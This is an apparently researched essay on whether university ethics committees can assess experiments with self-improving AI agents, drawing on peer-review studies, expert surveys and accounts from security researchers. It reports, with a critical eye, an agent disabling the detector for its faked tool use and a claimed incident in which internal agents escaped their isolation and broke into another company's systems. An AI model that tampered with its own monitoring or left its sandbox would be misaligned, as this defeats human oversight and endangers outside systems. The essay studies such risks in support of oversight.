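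Hardly any of the reviewers noticed the error. According to *Nihar Shah on LLMs, peer review and science integrity* (Makkuni, 2025), a student newspaper's report of a talk by Shah, 54 reviewers made no comment on the flawed part, 19 thought it was sound, and one wrote that it looked "really fishy". These numbers add up to 74, not 79, and Makkuni attaches them to the version with the most blatant error, although the 79 reviews covered all three versions. The exact count is therefore uncertain, but even if all five of the missing reviewers had caught the error, the total would be six out of 79.

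Shah names generalisability as an important limitation, and one paper at one conference is little evidence to generalise from. *AI Agent Swarms as Researchers* (2026) summarises controlled trials in which reviewers did better, finding between a quarter and a third of the errors or weaknesses that researchers had inserted into a manuscript. Training the reviewers helped little. This suggests that a short course may not improve a committee much, though a course in reviewing is different from years of work on the subject under review.

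A more specific question may help. *FLAWS* (Xi, Rao and colleagues, 2025) cites research in which reviewers judged each criterion less well when they judged several at once. In older tests, language models similarly found more errors when asked to look for errors than when asked for a general review. A committee that asks its expert "Is this plan safe?" may therefore learn less than one that asks "Which of the files used to measure the agent can it change?"

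### Quality and danger

All these experiments concern the quality of papers, which is a separate question from whether the research they describe is dangerous. Conference reviewers also see the results, whereas a committee has only a plan and must predict what the agent will do with it.

The findings on planted errors apply to university committees better than the findings on accept-or-reject decisions do, because a flaw in a proof and a flaw in a sandbox are both matters of fact that a qualified reader can find in the text. If most experts overlook a flaw in a proof when their job is to look for mistakes, they probably won't reliably find a flaw in a sandbox. But a committee can question the applicants before the experiment starts, and it probably has more time for one unusual project than a conference reviewer has for one of many papers.

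No comparable experiment has given machine learning experts several plans for self-improving agents and compared how dangerous they judged each plan to be. The existing evidence covers only their general opinions, which differ widely.

### What AI researchers think about self-improvement

The largest survey, from 2023, is already old and covers AI in general. In it, 1,321 AI researchers estimated the chance that future AI would cause human extinction or a similarly permanent loss of human power. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) gives their median answer as 5% and the mean as 16.2%. The mean is much higher because a minority gave very high numbers.

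For *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*, Field, Douglas and Krueger (2026) asked more directly about AI that does AI research, interviewing 25 researchers from leading companies, universities and elsewhere in August and September 2025. Twenty named the automation of AI research as one of the most severe and urgent risks from AI. Only two clearly dismissed the idea that AI systems could achieve recursive self-improvement, in which each system builds a better successor. The researchers disagreed on almost everything practical, such as how soon it might happen and what governments should do.

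The count of 20 should not be taken too literally. Field and colleagues invited 182 people, and those who agreed to talk may well have been more interested in the subject than those who didn't. Ten of the 25 came through personal contacts and recommendations. The count also depends on how the study is read, since *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) cites a chart in it as showing that 14 of 25 ranked the risk as serious or primary. One author, working alone, sorted the interviews into themes, and a language model helped to classify the answers for the charts, so nobody knows how well two human readers would have agreed.

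The division between companies and universities matters more here. Researchers at the leading AI companies mostly saw a fairly clear path to automated AI research. Academics more often expected major obstacles and doubted that progress would become explosive. Company researchers said that from inside the companies they had watched sceptical predictions fail, while sceptics replied that companies depend on investors' money and have reason to exaggerate. One PhD student said that academics who raise the subject risk being derided as crackpots, and a company researcher said that academics fear losing funding.

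A university committee would probably recruit its experts from academia, the more sceptical half of a divided field, and the members might mistake their shared doubts for a professional consensus. Recruiting only from companies would bias the committee in the other direction and add a commercial interest.

Familiarity with AI safety also seems to matter. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025), a survey of AI experts, found that many were highly skilled in machine learning but had little exposure to basic AI safety concepts, and that those who knew these concepts least were also the least concerned. People who already worry are more likely to read about safety, so this doesn't prove that learning about it makes people worry. But it does mean that a professor of machine learning may never have studied the question the committee needs answered.

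Expert opinion may have changed since the 2025 interviews, because the evidence has changed. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026) takes seriously the possibility of an intelligence explosion, in which AI speeds up AI research so much that years of progress happen in months or less. Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two pioneers of deep learning, contributed to the paper, as did researchers from OpenAI and Anthropic and Jeff Clune, who also co-wrote the *Darwin Gödel Machine*.

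Their argument depends partly on *r*, the returns to research effort. Better AI adds to the automated research workforce, but each further improvement is also harder to find. Each advance speeds up the next if *r* is above 1, but progress fades if *r* is below 1 because the growing difficulty outweighs the added workforce. Chan and colleagues cite estimates between 1.2 and 1.9 for three areas of AI research, which would mean acceleration once AI does all the research. They also call the evidence preliminary and sometimes mixed, since a shortage of computing power for experiments could hold progress back.

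Even the present pace is hard to judge. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, reports that AI did 1% of the company's research and development work with only broad human supervision in March 2026, and 26% by August. Chan and colleagues cite this figure but judge that productivity gains are still too small to set off an intelligence explosion, though newer systems are probably approaching that level. They also warn that systems that do well on benchmarks do not always speed up real work.

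So people with very different employers can agree that the danger deserves urgent attention without knowing how likely it is. Conitzer (2026) argues in *Is Recursive Self-Improvement Safe?* that researchers lack even clear frameworks for thinking about the likely outcomes. These views don't settle whether a particular university experiment is dangerous. The Darwin Gödel Machine rewrote the code around a fixed language model, which is far less than a company automating all its research, so a researcher could be very worried about the company and quite relaxed about the experiment.

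### The workshop dispute

The ICLR conference was due to host a workshop on recursive self-improvement in April 2026, and the organisers expected more than 500 people. David Krueger of the University of Montreal, one of the three researchers behind the interviews, told the online magazine Foom that it was "completely wild and crazy" and "unconscionable". He objected that the field was treating the subject like an obscure mathematical puzzle and ignoring its effects on society.

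Mingchen Zhuge of King Abdullah University of Science and Technology, the workshop's main contact, agreed by email that the organisers could make the emphasis on safety clearer, since nobody wants a stronger AI to get out of control. Zhuge said work on safety would be "very welcome", but thought the research was at an early stage and wanted to encourage a broad range of methods.

Krueger and Zhuge may not disagree much about what today's systems can do, since Krueger is judging where the research leads and Zhuge is describing where it is now. If both sat on a committee, they could accept every technical statement in a plan and still vote differently because only one of them counts distant consequences. More technical knowledge wouldn't resolve that. The committee's rules would have to specify which consequences count. Under the American Common Rule, boards should leave out the long-range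 effects of new knowledge.

### More members or more knowledge

Adding experts to a committee can do two things: it increases the number of opinions, and it may increase the knowledge behind them. A small calculation shows how different these are. Suppose five reviewers must decide whether a plan is dangerous, each is right 70% of the time, and their mistakes are independent. The majority is right if three, four or all five of them are right:

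10 × 0.7³ × 0.3² + 5 × 0.7⁴ × 0.3 + 0.7⁵ = 0.84

The committee is right 84% of the time, clearly better than any single member. But if each reviewer is right only 40% of the time, the same formula gives 32%, so the committee does worse than a single member.

| Each reviewer is right | One reviewer | Five, independent | Fifteen, independent | Any number who share the same errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
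| 70% of the time | 70% | 84% | 95% | 70% |
| 40% of the time | 40% | 32% | 21% | 40% |

A reviewer can do worse than a coin toss when the dangerous cases look reassuring. A phrase like "limited network access" sounds like a safeguard, and a reviewer who doesn't know what to ask next will tend to accept it. In Shah's experiment, far more reviewers called the flawed part sound than questioned it.

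The last column of the table is the least familiar but perhaps the most realistic, because reviewers who trained in the same field and read the same papers tend to miss the same things. In an extreme example, *AI Agent Swarms as Researchers* describes a panel of nine language models that made the same errors so often that it was worth about two independent votes. Nobody has measured this for human experts on self-improving agents. But the people Field et al. interviewed generally said that their colleagues shared their view of the risk, so three professors from one department may add little more than one would.

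An uninformed committee can also still judge poorly after a few experts join it. Suppose five members are each right 40% of the time, and two experts who are each right 70% of the time join them. If all seven vote independently, the majority is right only 47% of the time, so the university would do better to let one of the experts decide alone. The experts have to change the other members' minds as well as vote.

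A committee can check a technical flaw instead of voting on it. If one member notices that the agent can edit the code that monitors it, the others can verify this, so what matters is whether anyone notices. If each of five independent reviewers has a one in four chance of spotting the flaw, roughly the low end of the controlled trials, there is a 76% chance that at least one will. If each has only a one in 79 chance, the figure falls to 6%, and extra members hardly help.

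This way of pooling findings works best when reviewers miss different things. Litvak (2026), in *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, planted 100 errors in ten psychology papers and gave them to several AI systems. The best system caught 71 errors, and the systems together caught 93. Litvak did not count false alarms, which a real committee would have to sort through. The seven errors that every system missed were omissions, where Litvak had deleted information from the paper. The same weakness would be serious in a safety review, because a plan's fault may be something it leaves out. For example, the published safeguards of the Darwin Gödel Machine specified no event that would have stopped the run.

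A committee with a limited budget should therefore probably spend it first on one or two people who have built such agents and know how they fail, and choose any further experts for how differently they think. A written list of what every plan must contain would help with omissions, provided somebody also checks the quality of the contents.

### Why nobody can score the committees yet

The percentages in these calculations are assumptions. Replacing them with measured values would require a record of committees' verdicts on self-improving agents and of what happened afterwards, and no such record exists. Most projects involving these agents never go to a committee, because they have no human subjects. If a committee did refuse a project, nobody would learn whether it would have caused harm.

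If serious harm is rare, the projects approved by a lenient committee and a careful one will have equally clean records for years. Even 100 approved experiments without an accident would be compatible with a risk of up to about 3% per experiment, at the usual 95% confidence level. A 3% risk would be far too high if the harm could be very large. If somebody else's use of the published code caused harm later, that harm would be hard to trace to the original approval.

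Much of the relevant experience is also inside companies. Chan and colleagues report that existing reporting rules either do not properly cover companies' internal use of AI for research or do not specify what to report. They also describe an incident involving about 1,200 of OpenAI's internal agents, which were supposed to work on cybersecurity tests in isolation. The agents coordinated with one another, gained unauthorised internet access and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. A committee could learn from this how a sandbox can fail, but the incident was not a university experiment in self-improvement, and it cannot show whether a review committee would have spotted the weakness beforehand.

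Researchers would also have to agree on what counts as a bad outcome. Several people Field and colleagues interviewed saw a problem with "red lines", limits that should trigger a strong response when an AI system crosses them. A precise limit, such as a test score, is easy to check but may have little to do with the danger, while a limit that describes the danger itself is hard to measure. Judging a committee's record would raise the same problem, because it is not obvious how to score a run like that of Agent 114, which disabled its detector but hurt nobody.

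## What committee members know about AI

Nobody seems to have tested how much review committee members know about machine learning. Researchers have surveyed members about training and guidance, interviewed them and watched them at work. These studies show how prepared members feel and what they do when they don't understand something, but a member who feels prepared can still miss a flaw in a sandbox.

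### What the surveys measured

*Evaluation of Gender-Neutral Language in IRB Guidance and Informed Consent Templates* (2025), one of the larger recent surveys of American boards, did not cover AI. About 640 people responded, nearly half of them IRB chairs. They chose the topics on which their board had written guidance from a list that included pregnancy, contraception, minors' right to consent and related matters. More than a quarter of those who answered had guidance on none of them, and several explained that their institution did no research of that kind. This suggests that boards write guidance for the studies that reach them, and few experiments on self-improving agents reach them.

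*Knowledge needs of research ethics committees for the integration of ethics* (Stahl, Aucouturier and colleagues, 2025) reports a European survey that asked committee members and other ethics experts what training committees needed on new technologies. The survey received 261 responses, 147 of them from committee members. The link went out through mailing lists and social media, so the response rate is unknown, and people who care about training were probably more likely to reply.

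Respondents also chose how detailed the training should be. The most popular choice, with 111 votes, was training on a technology applied in a broad area, such as AI in healthcare. Only 23 people chose a more specific kind of technology, and the questionnaire's example of that was machine learning. Even machine learning is a very broad subject for someone who has to judge whether a program can edit the code that monitors it.

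People may want a broad course because they can ask a specialist about the details, so this preference doesn't prove that members know little. The survey also ran in November and December 2022, just as ChatGPT came out, and members have probably seen far more AI since then.

Older research supports this. Stahl and colleagues describe the typical REC as mostly doctors, bioethicists and people trained in biomedical statistics, with little experience of programming or machine learning. *A Scoping Review of Empirical Research on Research Ethics Board Membership* (Tumilty, Young and colleagues, 2025) examined 38 studies published by early 2022. Only a minority found that boards lacked expertise in general, but problems were common in less familiar areas, including data science and cutting-edge technology.

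The most direct recent testimony comes from Tanzania, where Haule, Mloka and Aboud (2026) interviewed 15 members and 10 administrators from ten health research committees in 2023 and 2024 for *Exploring the operational challenges of navigating ethical oversight*. One of the members was an information technologist. An administrator said that staff could check that forms were complete, but that evaluating an algorithm for fairness or bias was "beyond our capacity". Another said that most training still dealt with conventional ethics and clinical trials.

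Lack of money explains some of this. A few applications waited two or three months because the committee could not afford to review them, and a wealthy university would not have that problem. But the administrators were talking about medical AI, which is much closer to their usual work than a self-improving agent is.

A better survey would not be hard to design. In the early drug trials questionnaire of the Center for Survey Research's *National Survey of IRB Chairs* (2025), chairs rate whether their board is prepared, meaning it has enough expertise and information, to analyse the risks and decide whether researchers have reduced them enough. Somebody could ask the same questions about AI agents, though the answers would still measure confidence. They could also measure knowledge by briefly describing an agent and asking which of its safeguards the agent could switch off.

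### Inside Scottish university committees

Most of this evidence is about health research, whereas a computing laboratory would usually deal with a university committee. Dove and Douglas (2023), in *Ethics governance in Scottish universities*, studied such committees in 2021 and 2022. Twelve of the 14 universities they approached took part. They analysed policy documents, interviewed 23 members and administrators, and watched six meetings online, each at a different university. They did not focus on AI, but they learned a good deal about how members cope with work outside their own field.

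Most members had learned the job by doing it. Some had watched a more experienced colleague, and others relied on what they knew from submitting applications or reviewing journal articles. Only three of the 23 mentioned formal education in ethics. One chair said the training taught members to check whether applicants had filled in the consent form and given enough information, but barely covered the ethical issues themselves. In meetings, members likewise went through the paperwork closely but seldom explored an ethical problem in depth, which interviewees saw as a weakness.

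Members also disagreed about their remit. They often described it as research involving human subjects, but they were unsure whether it covered archives, open data and people who only test a service. They debated whether it included the safety of the researchers. They generally thought they should leave research design alone unless it affected participants, though some offered suggestions when they knew the method. If a project involved a self-improving agent, that habit would lead them away from the research design, which is the part of the plan that makes it dangerous.

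When a method was unfamiliar, members turned to colleagues who understood it, and a few committees invited applicants to meetings to discuss the ethical issues. Some also wanted applicants to help train their members. Dove and Douglas want more of this. It would help with an agent experiment, because the applicants know best which files the agent can edit, but the committee would then be learning about the danger from the people who want its approval.

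Data protection is perhaps the best precedent for AI, because it too was a technical subject that committees had to take on quickly. After the law changed, some universities trained their committee members and brought data protection officers to meetings. Members still felt they knew too little and worried about missing something. This is discouraging because data protection has published rules and universities employ specialists in it, whereas a committee faced with a self-improving agent would have no rulebook and no obvious person to consult.

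At one university that faced a similar problem, another department approves the risk assessment before the application reaches the ethics committee, so the committee can see that somebody competent has checked it. A university could do the same for AI agents by having its computer security staff test the sandbox first.

### Borrowing an expert

American policy has let institutional review boards (IRBs) use consultants since 1966, as Serpico, Rahimzadeh and colleagues (2022) note in *Institutional Review Board Use of Outside Experts*. A 2022 national survey by Serpico and colleagues found that 55.4% of responding IRBs used them. Of those that did, 95% used them less than once a month, and 91.5% thought the effect on the review was positive overall. Only 18.4% of the boards approached replied, and boards that use consultants may have been more willing to answer.

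Boards usually found a consultant by calling an expert they already knew (83.3%). This works well in a hospital, where somebody will know a specialist in almost any disease. A board that has never reviewed an AI agent may know nobody suitable, or only a professor in the applicant's own department.

When Bruce Gordon, the Nebraska IRB chair, inspects other boards for accrediting agencies, one test is whether they know when to seek help, Kusterbeck reports. Gordon asks how they would review a trial in pediatric neuro-ophthalmology without a specialist among their members, and hopes to hear that they would bring in a consultant. The name of that specialty makes the need for a consultant obvious. But the plan for the Darwin Gödel Machine, the coding agent that rewrites its own program, could look like ordinary software engineering, and a board might think that one member who can program is enough.

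Who a board thinks it is missing depends on what it sees as its purpose. Jill Opalesky, who directs the programme that protects research participants at Virginia Commonwealth University, told Kusterbeck that IRBs most lacked community members, former prisoners and people from the cultures under study. That list is reasonable for protecting participants, but none of these people would be likely to spot a faulty sandbox.

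*Ethics Review of AI research* (Kerasidou, Melham and colleagues, 2025) describes a half-day workshop in March 2024 at which researchers and committee members discussed how the University of Oxford reviews AI projects. Oxford's central ethics committee has since begun to set up a panel of specialist advisers and a register of studies that use or develop AI, and it is considering training for members.

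With a panel, a committee would not have to find an expert at short notice, and with a register it could look up how it had handled earlier projects. Somebody must still decide which projects the panel sees. The workshop recommended classifying types of AI research as high-risk or low-risk. If research on systems that can change their own code counted as high-risk, and every high-risk project went to the panel, a committee would not need to recognise the danger on its own.

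### The new AI questions

American institutional review boards (IRBs) have had little official guidance on AI, and Report on Research Compliance (2024) described their approach as "a kind of DIY strategy". In September 2025, Northeastern University began piloting its own form, which researchers submit whenever a human-subjects study involves AI, even if only to transcribe interviews. On it, they explain how they will tell participants about the AI and what risks it poses, such as bias and hallucinations, which are false statements that a model presents as fact (Northeastern University, *New Form*, 2025). The form does not change what the IRB expects of a study.

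PRIMR, a professional association for people who work in research ethics, sells courses on reviewing AI. One introductory session covers common uses of AI in research, essential terms and review strategies. PRIMR warns in the description that boards often lack the tools and knowledge for a thorough review, which is plausible, though it has a financial interest in saying so. The session would help a member follow the discussion but is unlikely to teach anyone to find the weak point in an AI agent's permissions.

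The most thorough of these tools is the MRCT Center's *Framework for Review of Clinical Research Involving AI* (2025). The MRCT Center, which works on the ethics and conduct of clinical trials, wrote it with WCG, a company that runs commercial IRBs. Their task force had technical knowledge, since it included people from Google DeepMind, Microsoft Research and the Mayo Clinic.

A reviewer using the framework starts with seven questions. The first is whether the project is research, and the second is whether it involves human participants. If it doesn't, IRB review is generally unnecessary. Review of the Darwin Gödel Machine would have ended at the second question, before anyone asked what the system was for or what could go wrong.

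If a board carried on anyway, it would find the later questions better than one might expect. Several come close to what an agent experiment needs.

| What a reviewer of a self-improving agent needs to know | Closest question in the MRCT framework | What is still missing |
|---|---|---|
| Where the data came from, and whether people agreed to its use | Detailed questions on sources, consent and privacy | Very little |
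| Whether the system treats groups of people unfairly | Whether the data represent the people affected | Very little, for medical uses |
| What the agent may do without a person's approval | Whether the AI will run autonomously or unsupervised | Actions on a computer, as opposed to decisions about patients |
| How far the agent may change itself | Whether the AI is "locked" or adaptive, and what limits apply | An agent that rewrites its own code |
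| What the agent can reach | Whether the data can stay on a secure platform | Networks, accounts and other people's machines |
| Whether the agent can raise its score by cheating | How researchers will measure accuracy and errors | Tampering with the measurement |
| What would stop the experiment | How researchers will detect and respond to unexpected events | An event that would end the run, even with no participants at risk |
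| What others could do with the published code | What information the public will receive | Any harm from publication |

Data, bias and consent are well covered, but they matter least here, because a coding agent that practises on public test problems may use no personal data. A board could adapt the questions on autonomy, self-change and unexpected events fairly easily, in most cases just by replacing "risk to participants" with "risk to anyone".

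The other three subjects need new questions. A secure platform keeps outsiders away from the data, whereas a sandbox has to keep the agent away from outsiders, so a plan could protect the data well and still contain the agent badly. The question about accuracy assumes that the system will not interfere with its own test, but Agent 114 did so when it removed the markers that exposed its faked tool use. The framework also treats openness as a benefit to participants and the public, which it usually is in medicine but may not be in research on AI risk.

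The task force is not to blame for these gaps, because it set out to protect people in clinical research. But the gaps show that adding AI experts is not enough if those experts are told to consider only participants.

Under the framework, researchers and the board also agree in advance which changes in performance or risk will trigger a new review, which is a good idea for systems that keep changing. Oxford may try a similar "rolling review" of projects likely to change a good deal. For a self-improving agent, a committee would have to rely almost entirely on limits set in advance, because it could not review each new version. The Darwin Gödel Machine began a new round roughly every four hours. But the committee could require the run to pause automatically if, say, an agent touched the monitoring code.

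Even with a perfect list of questions, a committee needs somebody who can judge the answers. If the committee is told that an agent has "limited network access", a member who knows how these agents work would ask which addresses the agent could reach and whose passwords it could read.

### Whether boards could learn

Boards have coped with new kinds of research before. During the Ebola epidemic in West Africa and the later global pandemic, Gordon's IRB thought it needed a new process for emergency research and set up a rapid response board. It then found that reviewing this research was much like reviewing a study of critically ill patients. Gordon adds that once a board is comfortable with a new technology, such as whole genome sequencing, it may find that some of its early precautions were unnecessary.

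Those at the Oxford workshop were similarly confident. They generally agreed that existing principles and committees were a good basis for reviewing AI research, provided the process became faster and more flexible. Some were more worried about committees being too cautious and treating every project that mentioned AI as high-risk. Many AI researchers don't see the ethical issues their work raises as exceptional, according to a review by Bouhouita-Guermech, Gogognon and Bélisle-Pipon (2023), *Specific challenges posed by artificial intelligence in research ethics*.

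Experience reviewing drug trials can help committee members judge AI risk. Members who have it are used to asking what would make the researchers stop, a question that the Darwin Gödel Machine's published safeguards left open. They are also used to applicants who are too optimistic about their own projects.

Most of the evidence that boards learn is testimony from the people who run them. A board may grow more comfortable with a technology because it has come to understand it, or only because nothing has gone wrong yet. Nobody seems to have tested boards' knowledge of genetics before and after they got used to it.

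Boards also need practice to learn, and genome studies gave them plenty because those studies involved people and therefore needed review. Most agent experiments don't involve people, so they don't need it. If a university ran three a year and one in ten reached its committee, the committee would see one about every three years. Among Dove and Douglas's interviewees who gave their length of service, half had been in their role for between one and a half and five years, so at that rate many members would see one such project or none. A central committee or a shared register could collect more cases, but only if laboratories had to submit them.

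A committee's mandate also limits how it can use what it knows about AI. The Oxford workshop did not settle how a committee should assess AI's wider effects on society, and Kerasidou and colleagues suggest that funders and other bodies may be better placed to do it. American boards have even less freedom because the Common Rule limits their consideration of long-range effects, so even a board that understood agents thoroughly could lack the authority to act on most of what it knew.

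A university can widen its ethics committee's mandate much faster than it can train the members. One of the Scottish universities already requires ethics review for every research project, including undergraduate work based only on reading. Projects that meet listed "sensitive" criteria go to two reviewers, and the rest go to one, who can send back any that the applicant has misclassified. A project on a self-improving agent would at least be reviewed there. But if the criteria did not mention such agents and the reviewer mistook the project for routine software testing, it would get the ethics approval that the Darwin Gödel Machine never had, without anyone having examined the risk more closely.

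## What computing researchers report about ethics review

Committee members can describe what they find hard to judge, but applicants know things that members don't, such as what their applications left out. Several surveys and interview studies since 2015 have collected applicants' views. None covers self-improving agents, and most respondents study computer security, the internet or online data.

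### Why security researchers are the closest stand-in

Security researchers look for weaknesses in software and networks, sometimes by attacking them. Internet measurement researchers often send test traffic to huge numbers of machines to learn how the network works. Both groups run programs that can affect computers whose owners never agreed to take part and may never find out. A self-improving agent that escaped its sandbox would also put those owners at risk.

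Amin, Athar and colleagues (2025), in *Navigating the Ethics of Internet Measurement*, interviewed 16 of the 26 researchers in one measurement group in the European Union, who spoke openly about their accidents. One scan of a million addresses overwhelmed a router that its operators had misconfigured, and nobody could connect through it. A doctoral student's first active measurement disconnected the student's own institute from the internet. Another researcher was running a machine that attackers could break into, and a botnet, a network of hijacked computers, began using it. Traffic from real people then started to arrive, and the researcher discarded the data.

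The group's precautions would suit an agent experiment too. They test a program in the lab first, then on the network of someone who has agreed to the test, and then on the open internet at a low rate. They attach contact details to their traffic so that anyone affected can ask them to stop. One interviewee advised against starting a scan at the weekend because people don't answer then if something breaks.

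Some damage goes unreported. An operator whose mail server crashes may restart it repeatedly without learning that a researcher's scan was the cause. A researcher can therefore follow good practice, hear no complaints and still have done harm. An AI agent that strayed onto somebody else's server could go unnoticed in the same way.

### What security papers report

Sri Ramulu, Gonzalez Rodriguez and colleagues (2025), in *Ethics in Computer Security Research*, examined all 1,154 papers published in 2024 at the four leading security conferences. They found no discussion of ethics in 839 (73%). A further 270 had a separate ethics section, and 45 discussed ethics elsewhere in the text.

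Ethics did not come up in 839 of the 1,154 papers, but many of those contained only proofs, system designs or methods for detecting flaws, and the conferences did not yet require an ethics discussion. The omissions are therefore less serious than the total suggests, and it is more useful to compare papers with and without human subjects. Ethics came up in 102 of the 116 papers with human subjects (88%), but in only 213 of the other 1,038 (21%). Almost all the papers with human subjects mentioned a review committee's approval, compared with 52 of the others (5%). A paper on a self-improving agent would usually have no human subjects.

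When security researchers write about ethics, they mostly report steps they have taken. In 257 papers they mentioned disclosure, which means telling a software's makers about a fault, normally before publishing it. They reported a committee's approval in 121 papers and an exemption from review in 19.

The balance of harm and benefit is harder to assess. Sri Ramulu and colleagues say in their summary that the papers lack it, yet they counted it in 159 papers, more than any other ethical principle they looked for. That is half of the papers that discuss ethics at all, but only 14% of all papers. The count also includes papers that merely state their research did no harm, so it doesn't show how carefully anyone weighed harm against benefit. Only 18 papers dealt with whether the burdens fell unfairly on some groups.

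The counts are approximate. After the first 460 papers, only one person classified each paper, and the lead author checked a random tenth of the total. The counts also cover only published papers, so they omit projects that researchers abandoned or that conferences rejected on ethical grounds.

Discussion of ethics has become more common. Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2022), in *Ethics in Security Research*, searched 6,078 papers from five conferences between 2003 and 2021 and found ethical considerations in 621 (10%). In 247 cases the researchers had approached a review committee or a similar department. Committees exempted 35 of these studies, about one in seven, because they found no human subjects, so those researchers got an answer about the committee's remit but not about the risk of their work.

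### What committees cannot check

Sri Ramulu and colleagues also interviewed 24 security researchers, some of whom had reviewed papers or served on conference ethics committees. The interviewees reported that most university committees cannot advise on technical study designs and usually don't review them in detail. The European measurement researchers had similar experiences. One described committees that were created for medical faculties and had no computer scientists: "they have no idea what we were talking about". Another thought the doctors on such committees mainly ask whether anyone will die.

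The applicant then largely controls what the committee knows. One of the 24 security researchers had seen colleagues give a committee as little information as possible to get an easy approval. Amin and colleagues point out that an honest application can also mislead, because a simple technical description may hide a serious ethical problem. They give the example of internet censorship research, where a test of whether people can reach a website may get round a government's block, which could put somebody in legal trouble or in danger. A committee that doesn't know this cannot judge the study, however carefully it reads the application.

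A plan for the Darwin Gödel Machine could have truthfully described the detector for faked tool use without mentioning that the agent could disable it.

Adding a specialist might not be enough. One measurement researcher reported trouble judging the risks of measurement research and doubted that a committee would do better. Another said it is very hard to predict what might go wrong with active measurements.

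Many researchers have no review committee to consult. Zhang, Liu and colleagues surveyed 248 people in security research, about 92% of them in China, and only 40 (16%) said that their institution had a review committee for any subject. The published results conflict on whether these committees could guide security research, with 15 respondents saying in one place that theirs could and 15 saying in another that it could not. Either way, at most 25 of the 248 had a committee that could help.

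When Zhang, Liu and colleagues asked researchers how they had learned ethics rules, 63% said they had taught themselves and 9% named review committees or similar bodies. About 40% had been unsure whether one of their projects carried ethical risks. Most relied on their own judgment to identify the sensitive parts.

Conference reviewers depend on researchers' own accounts as much as university committees do. One of the security researchers doubted that a reviewer could ever establish whether somebody had done research ethically: "You can determine if they address the ethics issues in their write-up". Researchers who had dealt with conference ethics committees mostly found them helpful, but one said that members don't always know the subject of the papers they receive.

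### Disagreement among researchers

Several of the 24 interviewees thought reviewers were inconsistent. One complained that colleagues who insist ethics is clear-cut would object to an attack on an American company's firewall but accept a breach of China's national firewall. Another had a study judged unethical by a reviewer who wrongly assumed that students at that university share rooms. The reviewer could have cleared up the second case by asking the applicant, but the first is a disagreement about whose systems deserve protection.

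The interviewees also disagreed with each other. Some would reject any paper with serious ethical faults, and others would publish it so that people could learn from the mistake. One had red lines, such as never involving people in a study without their knowledge. Another thought it could be unethical "to not do a little harm" if a lot of good came of the research.

*Beyond the Belmont Principles* (Vitak, Shilton and Ashktorab, 2016) surveyed 263 researchers who used online data, such as social media posts, and found that discipline explained very little of the difference in their ethical views. In earlier interviews, researchers had tended to blame other disciplines for lax standards. The survey respondents largely agreed that researchers should consult colleagues and review committees, and should remove people from a dataset on request. They were divided about deceiving participants and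 ignoring a website's terms of service, but the disciplines differed significantly only on deception. So a committee that recruits a computer scientist gains technical knowledge but can't predict that person's ethical views from their discipline.

Feitelson (2021), in *We do not appreciate being experimented on*, also surveyed people on the receiving end of research. The survey covered 168 open-source developers and 56 software researchers, after a study in which University of Minnesota researchers sent deliberately flawed code to the maintainers of Linux. The university's IRB had decided that the study was not human-subjects research, and only about 13% of each group agreed. Most of the surveyed researchers thought the IRB was wrong, while the remaining developers split evenly between "wrong" and "hard to tell".

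The two groups also differed on what was worst about the study. Researchers most often chose the waste of the maintainers' time, but developers were more worried that faulty code could have reached the published software. The maintainers were arguably human subjects, so an IRB that had accepted the case could have dealt with their wasted time and lack of consent, but the risk to everyone who uses Linux would still have been outside its usual concerns. The developers seem to have seen this risk to outsiders more readily than the researchers did, and a self-improving agent poses the same kind of risk.

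Feitelson therefore wants committees to consider the communities that research affects. A committee reviewing an agent experiment could start with the people who run the university's network. Feitelson also argues that the danger of studying malicious software is a safety issue rather than an ethical one, like the danger of explosives in a chemistry laboratory. By that reasoning, safety inspectors rather than an ethics committee would be responsible for checking an agent's sandbox.

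### Complaints and the wish for early advice

Delay is a common complaint. One security researcher reported waiting about three months for a committee's reply, and the measurement researchers also found review slow. Some also thought it did little to address ethics. A measurement researcher had never seen a committee take a strong stand on ethics and thought committees exist to make concerns go away. A security researcher noted that an American IRB's approval shows that a study complies with the Common Rule but doesn't mean other researchers would consider it ethical.

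Yet many researchers want advice, including some who complain. A few of the security researchers said that committees had suggested improvements or asked about things the researchers had overlooked, and that sharing the responsibility was reassuring. One measurement researcher wanted somebody else to weigh the risks and benefits, because a person who finds a topic interesting is probably biased towards it. In the survey by Vitak and colleagues, 58% had discussed research ethics with a review committee at least once. On average, respondents rated the idea that researchers should ask such committees for advice 4.03 out of 5, compared with 4.27 for asking colleagues. In the survey with mostly Chinese respondents, few had a committee, and setting one up was their top recommendation.

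Researchers particularly value early advice. One measurement researcher recommended talking to the committee "very early", partly because the time review takes affects what a project can attempt. A security researcher said that a method is very hard to change once a team has committed to it. Conference review comes later still, when the harm may already have happened. Many of the 24 supported a field-wide body that would answer questions while researchers are still designing a study.

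These wishes are compatible with the complaints. Researchers dislike waiting for a verdict from people who don't understand the work, and they would welcome knowledgeable help while they can still change the plan.

Early advice can work alongside formal approval, which a committee can grant in stages. One measurement project got permission for four months, then six, then another six that covered scanning the internet, and finally for continuous scanning. The researcher described this as part of the burden of review, but it would be a sensible arrangement for a self-improving agent. A committee could approve a short run with no network connection, look at the logs, and then decide about a longer one.

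### How far to trust these accounts

All of this comes from researchers' own accounts, and the studies found their participants in very different ways.

| Study | Who answered | How the team found them | Response rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vitak and colleagues | 263 users of online data | About 2,800 emails, plus mailing lists and social media | Unknown |
| Feitelson | 168 developers and 56 researchers | Emails to 2,000 active developers and 151 published researchers | 9% and 30% |
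| Zhang, Liu and colleagues | 248 people in security research | Online survey, with no account of how people were invited | Unknown |
| Sri Ramulu and colleagues | 24 security researchers | Personal invitations through professional contacts | Not reported |
| Amin and colleagues | 16 measurement researchers | Invitations to all 26 members of one group | 62% |

People who volunteer to talk about ethics probably care about it more than most. None of the 24 security researchers was indifferent, and Sri Ramulu and colleagues think this is partly because of who agreed to take part. Several described dropping ideas because they could find no ethical way to carry them out, but a committee exists largely for researchers who wouldn't drop them, and those researchers are unlikely to volunteer. Feitelson likewise suspects that people with strong opinions about the Linux study were more likely to answer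 the survey, while those who didn't care deleted the email.

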